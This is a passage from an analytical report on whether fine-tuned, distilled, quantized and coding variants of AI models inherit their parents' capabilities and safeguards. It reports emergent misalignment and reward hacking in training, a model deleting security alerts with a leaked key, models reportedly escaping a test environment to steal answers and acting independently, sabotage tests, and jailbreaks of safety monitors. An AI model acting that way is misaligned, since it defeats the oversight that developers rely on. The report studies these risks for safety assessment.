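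| Training on carefully cleaned scientific text | Science and engineering | 10% | about 5 | about 40 |
| The same training | Mathematics | 10% | over 67 | over 660 |

Every row exceeds a fourfold trigger, although none of the training added more than a tenth of the parent's computation.

The last two rows describe the same training, yet its value differs more than tenfold between science and mathematics. After fine-tuning, a model no longer has a single effective compute that holds for every skill. InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues' fine-tuned version of GPT-3, is an extreme case. Davidson and colleagues estimated its gain at more than 3,900 for following instructions but found no gain on many language benchmarks, so testing on those benchmarks alone would have missed the improvement.

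Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single one of these estimates. Many of the parent models had also received little or no post-training, so they were easier to improve than a finished product model would be.

Training a model to reason step by step has broader effects. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared reasoning models with the models they were probably trained from. On a set of difficult science questions, o1's improvement over GPT-4o was equivalent to that from a ninefold increase in training computation. For other pairs of models, the estimated equivalent increase ranged from 1 to 100 times and centered on about 10, although the reasoning models had probably used less than 20 percent more computation than their parent models. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth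 of the benchmarks but rose by more than 5 percentage points on most of the others.

Part of this gain comes from letting the model think longer when it answers. Epoch AI's estimates for Anthropic's Claude models suggest that training and longer thinking contribute about equally. If the two effects multiply, training alone accounts for about a threefold increase, which would have passed OpenAI's old doubling trigger but not Anthropic's fourfold one. The estimate is uncertain, partly because Epoch AI had to guess which parent model each reasoning model came from.

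General benchmarks would probably catch a change this broad. The effects of more specialized reinforcement learning are harder to detect with tests that don't resemble the training. In experiments with reasoning problems of varying length, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that the benefit shrank gradually as the test problems differed more in length from the training problems. Training helped most on problems at the edge of what the model could already do. A screening test therefore needs questions similar to the variant's training problems, at a difficulty where the parent model sometimes fails.

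### What a student keeps

A small model distilled from a larger one can keep much of the larger model's ability in mathematics and programming, so a model's size can be a poor guide to what it has learned. DeepSeek trained existing Qwen and Llama models on output from R1. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), the resulting models with 32 and 70 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on tasks in both fields. DeepSeek also found that distillation worked better on small models than applying the same reinforcement learning to them directly.

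The benefit of distillation varies with the size of the student model. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), distillation raised the scores of a student with 0.6 billion weights by 4.3 points on a mathematics benchmark and 3.7 on a programming benchmark. A student with 1.7 billion weights gained 2.6 and 2.4 points, respectively. A student with 8 billion weights lost a point in mathematics and gained 0.6 in programming. The larger students still had plenty of room to improve on both benchmarks, so a ceiling on the scores does not explain the pattern.

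What a student model learns also depends on its teacher. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) tested students with fewer than a billion weights, small enough to run on a device. A reasoning model scored 88.6 on a checklist for good summaries, and its students scored 75.1, or 85 percent of the teacher's score. Another teacher of the same size, without reasoning training, scored 68.8, and its students scored 56.9, about the same as before distillation. For classification, the best students came from a third teacher, a pipeline built on a much larger model.

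Distillation can also affect knowledge and skill differently, which matters for biological weapons because making one requires both. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) tested the two separately using invented facts, each a table of random digits that a model could only memorize. They trained one teacher model on five extra tables and another to combine the results of several lookups in a new way. Each student model wrote its own answers, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards its teacher's.

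Averaged over four models, students of the skilled teacher solved 79 percent of problems with a structure they had never seen, compared with under 1 percent for students of a teacher without the skill. Students of the knowledgeable teacher answered 13 percent of simple questions about the new tables and 0.5 percent of questions that required linking several tables. In a test with real questions, distillation raised competition mathematics scores by 6.5 points but did not improve recall of recent facts.

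The cause lies largely in how training measures the difference between the two models. Let s and t be the student's and the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. Tang and Yang's main experiments minimized the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ s log(s/t),

while the forward version is

Σ t log(t/s).

Suppose the teacher gives the right digit a probability of 0.9, the student gives it 0.001, and they agree on the relative odds of the other digits. Differentiating both formulas shows that the forward version pushes the student towards the right digit about 100 times as hard as the reverse version, which has little effect on answers the student would almost never give. When Tang and Yang switched to the forward version, much more of the factual knowledge transferred to the student.

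*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) found a similar imbalance between reasoning and factual recall when students already had substantial knowledge before distillation. The reasoning gains survived later training, but the disadvantage in recall shrank or reversed with larger teachers, and distillation earlier in training could improve both. A developer therefore can't assume that its student lacks the teacher's dangerous knowledge. Missing knowledge also offers little protection if the student has learned to combine facts well and the product lets it search the web.

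A student's general scores can fall as its special skill improves. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) used a science model with 8 billion weights to teach a general model of the same size, which raised the student's score on the target task from 19.3 to 31.3. When the teacher was first heavily specialized, its student scored even higher on the target task but lost much of its ability elsewhere. Under a rule based only on higher general scores, that student would be less of a concern than its parent.

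### Refusals after harmless training

Distillation passes on some behaviors more than others. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that students picked up their teachers' errors disproportionately, especially when training relied heavily on the teacher. A student can also become less safe even if its teacher behaves well, because any further training can weaken the student's existing refusals.

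Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data isn't intended to do so. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) describes experiments that trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. Both models became more willing to comply with harmful requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals weakened more in some categories of harm than in others, and poorly chosen training settings weakened Llama 2's safeguards further.

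Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) repeated the test for distillation in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They used Dolly to train three small models, each with a larger model from the same family as its teacher. They compared two versions of the training text, one with the markers that separate the turns of a chat and one with the same content as plain text. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on two benchmarks.

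| Student | Benchmark | Before distillation | After, plain text | After, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion weights | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |
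| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion weights | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

The same data barely weakened Qwen's refusals in one format but clearly weakened them in the other. Llama's results also depended heavily on the benchmark. In chat format, the success rate rose by 28 points on HarmBench but by 4 on SORRY-Bench, so a product group that ran only SORRY-Bench could easily have missed the problem.

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format is the main cause, but their further tests make this less certain. Llama's rate on HarmBench rose by only 1.3 points when the student used the chat format and the teacher did not, and the largest losses came when both used it. A developer would struggle to predict the damage from a description of the training data alone.

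Training a model to refuse jailbreak prompts can also make it more vulnerable to them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, collected o1-mini's responses to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three smaller models on those responses. They then tested the models on 3,150 other prompts. Jailbreaks succeeded against o1-mini 3.1 percent of the time. After training, the success rate rose from 5.0 to 21.6 percent for Gemma 2 and from 5.7 to 8.3 percent for Qwen3. Llama 3's increase from 12.5 to 13.9 percent was not statistically significant.

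Many of o1-mini's responses were careful discussions of sensitive subjects instead of plain refusals. Zhang and colleagues suspected that these borderline examples blurred the distinction between safe and harmful answers. Removing them reduced the damage and left two of the three models safer, but all three still lost some ability in mathematics.

Other distilled models have lost little safety performance. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six models distilled from R1 with the models they started from. On average, accuracy at recognizing risky content fell from 76.2 to 74.0 percent, and two measures of refusal fell by 1.3 and 4.9 points. Extra safety training then raised all three measures well above their original levels. A product group could apply such training after distillation.

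Safety can also improve in one respect while getting worse in another. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled reasoning models produced toxic text in response to ordinary prompts 20.3 percent of the time, compared with 17.7 percent for the standard models. Stereotyping rose from 4.9 to 10.5 percent, but leaks fell from 96.5 to 49.7 percent in one set of attempts to extract private information. An average of these results would hide the increase in stereotyping.

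### When rounding changes behavior

Quantization can change a model's refusals a great deal, even though it should be the easiest case for inheritance. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) examined 51 combinations of model and numerical format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine combinations, text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. In the worst case, a Llama model with a billion weights, compressed to 4 bits with GPTQ, scored 8.5 points higher on a measure of text quality, but its refusal rate fell by 68 points.

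The rounding method mattered. Seven of the eleven models compressed with GPTQ or AWQ, two common 4-bit methods, had this combination of good quality and weaker refusals. Among models stored at 5 bits or more in another popular format, no refusal rate changed by more than 2.7 points. Kadadekar also built a screening test for changes in how refusals begin and how long they are. It flagged all nine models and one borderline case, though he had calibrated it on the same set of models.

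Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that 4-bit quantization can change safety behaviour in either direction. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion weights, complied with 45.0 percent of 400 jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8 percent at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it had become more cautious without becoming better at recognizing harm. When given the start of a compliant reply, Qwen 2.5 went on to produce harmful content in 18.0 percent of cases at full precision and 24.2 percent at 4 bits. Qwen3 showed no significant change in either test.

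To find out why, Kaya changed the weights by random amounts of the same overall size as the rounding errors. On average, these changes had almost no effect on refusals. Reversing the real errors reversed the estimated shift, and scaling them scaled the shift roughly in proportion. The outcome therefore depends on the exact pattern of errors, so two 4-bit copies of the same parent model can behave differently, and a safe result for one doesn't show that the other is safe.

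A model's accuracy after quantization is a poor guide to whether its safeguards have weakened. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found that Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights held its accuracy on medical questions better than the other models, but at 4 bits its refusal rate for harmful medical requests fell from 37.3 to 30.7 percent. The differences between models were larger than any effect of quantization, so the choice of parent model still mattered most.

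Refusals often survive moderate compression. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) studied rounding of a model's working memory during a conversation, which leaves the weights unchanged. Gemma 2's refusal rate on HarmBench was 73.1 percent at 4 bits, almost the same as its original 72.8 percent, but fell to 13.4 percent at 2 bits. A developer could reasonably expect mild compression to cause fewer problems, but would need to test the finished copy to know.

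### Broad harm from narrow training

Fine-tuning can also change how a model responds to harmless requests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on programming examples that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including dangerous advice and calls for the end of humanity. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

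*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. When a product group trains a model on security exercises, the stated purpose of the exercises may therefore influence what else the model learns.

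Few product groups would deliberately train a model on bad code, but a model in reinforcement learning can find ways to pass its tests without doing the task properly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of cheating among the known causes of emergent misalignment, including in a developer's production training. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning of reasoning models, and traced much of the behavior to internal features associated with misaligned characters.

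Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. But other researchers have produced it in much smaller models, using different training data. The finding about size offers little reassurance to developers of frontier models, because their parent models are likely to be large.

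The effects of fine-tuning are also hard to measure. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes a model trained on harmless aesthetic preferences. Under the usual scoring method, 54 of its 918 coherent answers (5.9 percent) counted as misaligned, more than the 4.0 percent another group had reported after training on insecure code. Without a comparison group, a researcher could mistake a general loss of ability or weaker safety training for a new harmful tendency.

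Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models with thirteen training sets. For twelve of the sets, they also trained a comparison model on the same questions with good answers. The comparison models showed almost no increase in misalignment, so fine-tuning on a subject was not enough by itself to increase it much. The researchers also used 3,202 test items to score eight kinds of behavior separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate often misbehaved in quite different ways.

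Developers can reduce misalignment from fine-tuning by changing how they train the model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept more than 90 percent of the improvement on the task. Where early stopping was impossible, smaller training steps removed about three-quarters of the misalignment. OpenAI found that a small amount of further training on good examples could reverse misalignment, even when the examples had nothing to do with safety.

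*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that a more targeted remedy, blocking a small set of internal directions throughout training, reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. This worked in one model with 14 billion weights, so it may not transfer to others. Domingues and colleagues also warn that some remedies only hide the problem, so the model passes standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles its training data. A developer that uses such a remedy still has to test the model in the settings where people will use it.

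### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from data that has no apparent connection with it. Because of this effect, called subliminal learning, inspecting the training data for warning signs no longer works as a safeguard, as it could in the earlier experiments. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers give the teacher a trait, such as a preference for cats, and collect its answers to unrelated requests. They fine-tune a student on those answers and ask it about cats. In a common version, the teacher's answers contain only numbers.

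The effect is strongest when the two models started as the same model. The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that it does not appear when the teacher and student have different origins. This limits the danger for many phone models, which have a different design from their teacher. The effect is a greater concern when a company trains one version of a model on data produced by another version, which is a natural way to make a family of products.

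Later experiments have partly explained the mechanism. At most points in a text, teachers with different traits would choose the same next token. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that the trait is transmitted mainly through the few points where their choices would differ. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that a single direction in the teacher's internal activity accounted for most of the effect. Removing that direction while the teacher generated the data prevented nearly all of the transfer.

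A student model can acquire a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colors and found that a student could become fonder of a related color instead. A developer that tested only for the teacher's known fault could miss a related fault in the student.

The same route can carry properties more serious than a preference for a color or an animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites work in which students acquired backdoors, hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) found that weakened safety could pass from a teacher to a student through harmless-looking data. It recommends testing students with adversarial prompts even when the data appears benign. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in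 Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that removing suspicious content may not be enough.

A teacher model that behaves well has no bad traits to pass on, so subliminal learning is more a reason to check which model produced the training data than to distrust a well-tested parent. Product groups sometimes have access to internal versions that refuse less, such as those developers prepare for dangerous-capability tests. Data from such a version could be a poor choice for training a product, even if the data looked harmless.

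### Testing the finished variant

General benchmarks can help show that a model improved broadly, as most reasoning models did, but they are weak evidence that a specialized variant has not exceeded its parent's capabilities. A specialized variant needs dangerous-capability tests in the fields closest to its training. For a distilled model, the developer should also run those tests with the product's tools connected, since a web search can supply facts the model never learned.

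A variant with low general scores should still undergo these tests, because the scores may reflect what the model lost in other subjects. But the gpt-oss experiment gives little reason to repeat months of expert study after light training on an unrelated task, if the parent model was well below the threshold and its testers had drawn out its abilities thoroughly.

Safeguards need a separate check. Most of these experiments tested refusals in small open models without the external filters used in commercial products, so their results do not predict how much harm a large company's variant would do. Filters can compensate for weaker refusals, but they can also make them harder to notice. If the parent refuses 90 percent of dangerous requests and a filter stops 90 percent of the rest, 1 percent get through. If the variant refuses only 70 percent and the filter works as before, 3 percent get through.

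A team that tested the whole product would need about 770 prompts for each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With the filter switched off, it would need only about 60 to detect the fall in refusals. Giving the parent and the variant the same prompts would make the comparison more informative. The team should run the test on the final version, after any quantization, and examine each category of harm separately. Because the test needs so few prompts, a developer has little practical reason to assume that a variant refuses as reliably as its parent instead of testing it.

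## Coding-assistant and cybersecurity versions

Coding assistants are the hardest product versions to exempt from testing, because skill at repairing software carries over to attacking it, and a model that writes good software can also write software for AI research. Ordinary product training could therefore push one of OpenAI's Codex coding models over a threshold in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. For codex-1, in May 2025, OpenAI relied almost entirely on its assessment of the parent model. Less than nine months later, another Codex model became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

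| Model | Document | Made from | Published cyber results | Cyber rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| codex-1 | Addendum, 16 May 2025 | o3 | None | Below High |
| GPT-5-Codex | Addendum, 15 September 2025 | GPT-5 | "Significant improvement", without scores | Below High |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | System card, 18 November 2025 | An updated reasoning model | Three in-house evaluations and outside tests | Below High |
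| GPT-5.2-Codex | Addendum, 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Three in-house evaluations | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | System card, 5 February 2026 | Parent not named; combines strengths of GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2 | Three in-house evaluations and outside tests | High, as a precaution |

### Relying on the parent

OpenAI made codex-1 by giving o3 further reinforcement learning on real programming tasks. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) covers the Preparedness Framework in three short paragraphs. OpenAI had already found o3 below High in all three tracked areas, and it argued that the coding training had not substantially changed the model's most advanced capabilities, citing similar performance on SWE-bench. The Safety Advisory Group then placed codex-1 below High in every area. OpenAI published no cybersecurity or self-improvement scores for codex-1.

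The SWE-bench comparison is reasonable evidence, because a general gain in programming ability should have appeared on a test of program repair. However, OpenAI compared codex-1 with the version of o3 it announced in December 2024, and the addendum doesn't include a comparison with the version it released in April 2025. A program repair benchmark could also miss a gain in the ability to exploit flaws.

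OpenAI retested codex-1's safeguards. The model responded safely to at least 96 percent of ordinary disallowed requests in every category, slightly below o3 in several. It resisted jailbreaks about as well as o3 and refused 97 to 98 percent of requests for malicious software. Its access was also restricted, since it worked in an isolated container without internet access. OpenAI therefore had some evidence for all three premises of inheritance, although its evidence on capability was thin.

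OpenAI later relaxed the limit on access after users asked for more flexibility, letting them connect the agent to chosen websites or to the whole internet for each project. Users had this option by September, when OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 with similar coding training.

GPT-5-Codex inherited GPT-5's High rating and safeguards in biology. GPT-5 was below High in cybersecurity, so footnote 6 of the Preparedness Framework might have exempted GPT-5-Codex from new tests, but OpenAI tested it anyway. The *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) reports significant improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into in a series of steps. The Safety Advisory Group still found the model below High, but the addendum contains no scores to support that finding. It also contains no rating for AI self-improvement,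 which is surprising for a model trained to write software.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reported some scores two months later. GPT-5-Codex solved two of four cyber range scenarios that GPT-5 had failed. Later coding models also solved scenarios that the general models failed. The table compares each coding model with the general model of the same generation, using only scenarios where OpenAI reported results for both.

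| General model | Coding model | Scenarios | Solved by general model | Solved by coding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-Codex | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 | 7 | 8 |

The numbers are small, and GPT-5.1 may not be the direct parent of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But the coding model did better each time, so a developer would be unwise to assume that a coding version is no better at hacking than its parent.

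### Testing the coding model itself

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a larger departure. OpenAI built it on an updated reasoning model and trained it to use compaction, which lets a model continue a task after filling its context window (the amount of text it can consider at once). The company published a full system card for it, with five evaluations in biology and chemistry, three in cybersecurity and five in AI self-improvement. Three outside organizations also tested it: METR, the security company Irregular, and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models.

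OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. A model could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI concluded from past incidents that severe harm required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose one evaluation for each skill.

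OpenAI uses professional-level capture-the-flag challenges to test exploitation and counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. It tests complete attacks in the cyber range, where one success in 16 trials is a pass. A model with a 10 percent chance of success in each trial would pass a scenario about 81 percent of the time, so a pass shows that the model can complete the attack, though perhaps not reliably. CVE-Bench tests consistency. The model has to find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing their source code, and its score is its average success rate per attempt.

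OpenAI considers excellent results on all three evaluations necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because none of them includes the active defenses of a well-protected target. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short on the capture-the-flag challenges and on CVE-Bench, so the Safety Advisory Group recommended against a High rating.

OpenAI found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max much better at cybersecurity than its earlier models, while Irregular found it similar to GPT-5 or slightly worse. Both models solved 17 of Irregular's 18 easy challenges. Of the 17 medium challenges, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 9 and GPT-5 solved 11. GPT-5 also solved one of the six hard challenges, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved none.

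Compaction probably explains much of the disagreement. OpenAI let the model work through up to ten context windows, whereas Irregular had the necessary software but little time to experiment with it. An outside test can therefore underestimate a variant if the testers can't make full use of its new features. The Safety Advisory Group evidently saw this problem, since it asked OpenAI to keep ensuring that outside testers could draw out a model's full abilities. It also asked for harder cyber evaluations and faster work on safeguards.

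METR spent two weeks evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, mainly on AI research and on whether the model could survive independently of people. METR estimated that it could complete half of the tasks that take a person 2 hours and 42 minutes, up from 2 hours and 15 minutes for GPT-5. METR judged that further development was unlikely to create danger in either area within six months unless progress sped up considerably.

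A month later, OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding version of GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) is much closer to a system card than to the addenda for codex-1 and GPT-5-Codex, so the name OpenAI gives a document is evidently a poor guide to how much testing it did. The addendum describes four new evaluations in biology and chemistry and the same three in cybersecurity. OpenAI's leadership and the Safety Advisory Group decided that the model was not consistent enough to be rated High.

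The new model was less resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI accepted this because it did not expect people to use a coding model for conversation. That reasoning is fair for ordinary harmful chat, but it hardly justifies weaker resistance to jailbreaks aimed at hacking, which people could attempt in a coding tool.

### The first High rating

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model's launch on 5 February 2026 was the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but applied the rating because it was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three cyber evaluations and the company could no longer rule out High capability.

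GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex on capture-the-flag challenges. On CVE-Bench, it scored 90 percent and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 percent. OpenAI ran each of 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times, so the gap is about three successes in 102 attempts and could easily be due to chance. The clearest improvement was on the cyber range, where GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex solved eight.

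Some of the model's solutions surprised the testers. In one scenario, it set off so many alerts that the system blocked it from finishing. It then used a key it found in a log file to enter the alert system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI had left the key there by mistake and later removed it, but a real attacker could plausibly have used it too.

Outside results were again less clear-cut. Irregular's average success rates were as follows.

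| Type of challenge | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on simulated networks | 86% | 68% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

The general model did at least as well as both coding models in every category, whereas OpenAI found the reverse on its own cyber range. The comparison is imperfect because Irregular used different software to run the models. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in a separate Irregular test of planning and carrying out long attacks. A precautionary rating was sensible given this mixed evidence.

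The assessment also covered biology, where the model scored about as well as its predecessors and kept the High rating. In AI self-improvement, it stayed below High, although OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) called it the company's first model "instrumental in creating itself". Its self-improvement scores were close to or slightly below those of GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo Research measured how well the model could sabotage AI research when told to. The model's average best score was 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

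OpenAI also had to show that its safeguards were good enough. It trained the model to refuse harmful actions and added a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then decided whether their content was dangerous. OpenAI tracked risky behavior by account and could send suspicious requests to a weaker model.

Hired testers spent 1,375 hours trying to defeat the reasoning monitor and found six universal jailbreaks, which worked on all six sample requests. Another group spent 2,151 hours looking for dangerous content that the monitor would miss and found 132 confirmed examples. The UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours, which succeeded on 78 percent of a set of forbidden requests when allowed up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI concluded that the combined safeguards were sufficient, partly because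 anyone who got past one of them would still face detection and could lose access.

Even this assessment relied partly on tests of earlier models, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex, because the hired testers' campaigns ended in January. OpenAI acknowledged that the newer model could change some of the results but thought the changes would probably be small. This is plausible for a monitor that reads text from outside the model, but the results would be much weaker evidence about trained refusals.

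### The dispute over misalignment safeguards

Within days of the launch, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety commitments, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without misalignment safeguards that its framework required. These protect against, for example, a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their research.

The two sides disagree about one row of the framework's table of thresholds. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires, among other things, safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no exception for models with limited autonomy. In a neighboring column on risks, OpenAI says that a model able to bypass the company's controls could endanger its oversight "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy means the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long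 enough for something like a major cyberattack.

OpenAI argued that the condition in the risk column also limits the requirement. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, it called the wording ambiguous and said it had intended to require these safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Fortune that the model had completed the company's full testing and governance process (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

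The critics have the better reading of the text. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the Midas Project's account and reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. OpenAI's explanation of what it intended is believable, because safeguards against a model escaping control matter more if the model can act alone for a long time. But a company that wants an exception should write it into the framework before relying on it.

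OpenAI's defense also has a factual weakness. The company admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had used substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. In the same system card, it reported that US government testers had seen GPT-5.3-Codex make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work. This makes it harder to assume that the model lacks long-range autonomy, though it doesn't prove that the model could run a major attack by itself.

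OpenAI handled its uncertainty about cybersecurity and autonomy inconsistently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but for autonomy it treated a lack of evidence as enough to waive the misalignment safeguards. If it had applied the more cautious rule to both, even its own interpretation of the framework would have required those safeguards.

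OpenAI had some protection in place because it had begun monitoring its staff's use of Codex five months before the launch. But the monitoring worked after the fact, and the company conceded that it would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use. If the critics are right about the wording, that concession largely establishes that OpenAI did not meet the requirement.

The allegation also mattered legally because California had begun requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In February, the state attorney general's office told Fortune it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

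The argument resumed in July after the Hugging Face incident, in which two models broke out of a test environment to steal the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation and reportedly operated independently for days. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity, and the other was a stronger unreleased model. Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston argued that this was plainly long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). The incident shows how quickly an exemption based on limited autonomy can become obsolete, though it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

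By September, OpenAI had accepted that the requirement applied to its newest model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cites Astra's "cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously" as the reason the framework requires safeguards even for internal use. OpenAI monitors Astra's internal tool use with a system that can alert staff who are able to stop the model, and it requires Astra to pass alignment evaluations before internal use. OpenAI adopted much of what the critics had wanted while keeping its view that both conditions matter. It had promised to clarify the wording in a later version of the framework but does not appear to have done so yet.

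### Access for security professionals

Security professionals often need help that a cautious model would refuse, such as writing working exploits to test a client's defenses. A developer can provide it by training a separate model that refuses less, or by giving approved users more freedom with the same model.

OpenAI controlled access to GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced cyber abilities through a program called Trusted Access for Cyber. Anyone who logged in could use these abilities at first, but people who often used the riskiest ones had to verify their identity to keep them. The program covers penetration testing, malware analysis and similar work. Participants are still monitored and can lose access if they repeatedly seek help with harmful actions.

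OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to adjust its refusals, so that it can refuse a wider range of risky requests from users the company has flagged as potentially dangerous. This is another way to treat users differently without releasing a second model. OpenAI still needs to test each setting, because results from the strict setting are weak evidence of how the model treats everyone else.

When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, it counts any refusals that remain in its tests as correct answers. If the original assessment was sound, the parent model's rating should therefore carry over to a version that merely refuses less. A version that the developer also trains on security exercises needs new cybersecurity tests.

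It makes much less sense for a cybersecurity version to inherit its parent model's safeguards, since its purpose is to remove some of them. The developer has to rely more on identity checks, monitoring and limits on use. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that a malicious person might still pass its vetting. A useful assessment of a cybersecurity version would therefore test how easily an impostor could gain access and how quickly the developer would notice misuse, as well as what the model can do.

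### Coding models from other companies

xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, from August 2025, is a new model trained from the start on a mixture of data that emphasized code, so it is not a variant of the company's flagship, Grok 4. xAI nevertheless used Grok 4 as the standard for comparison. It repeated the flagship's evaluations except those for political bias, persuasion and flattery, because people could also use the coding model for general conversation.

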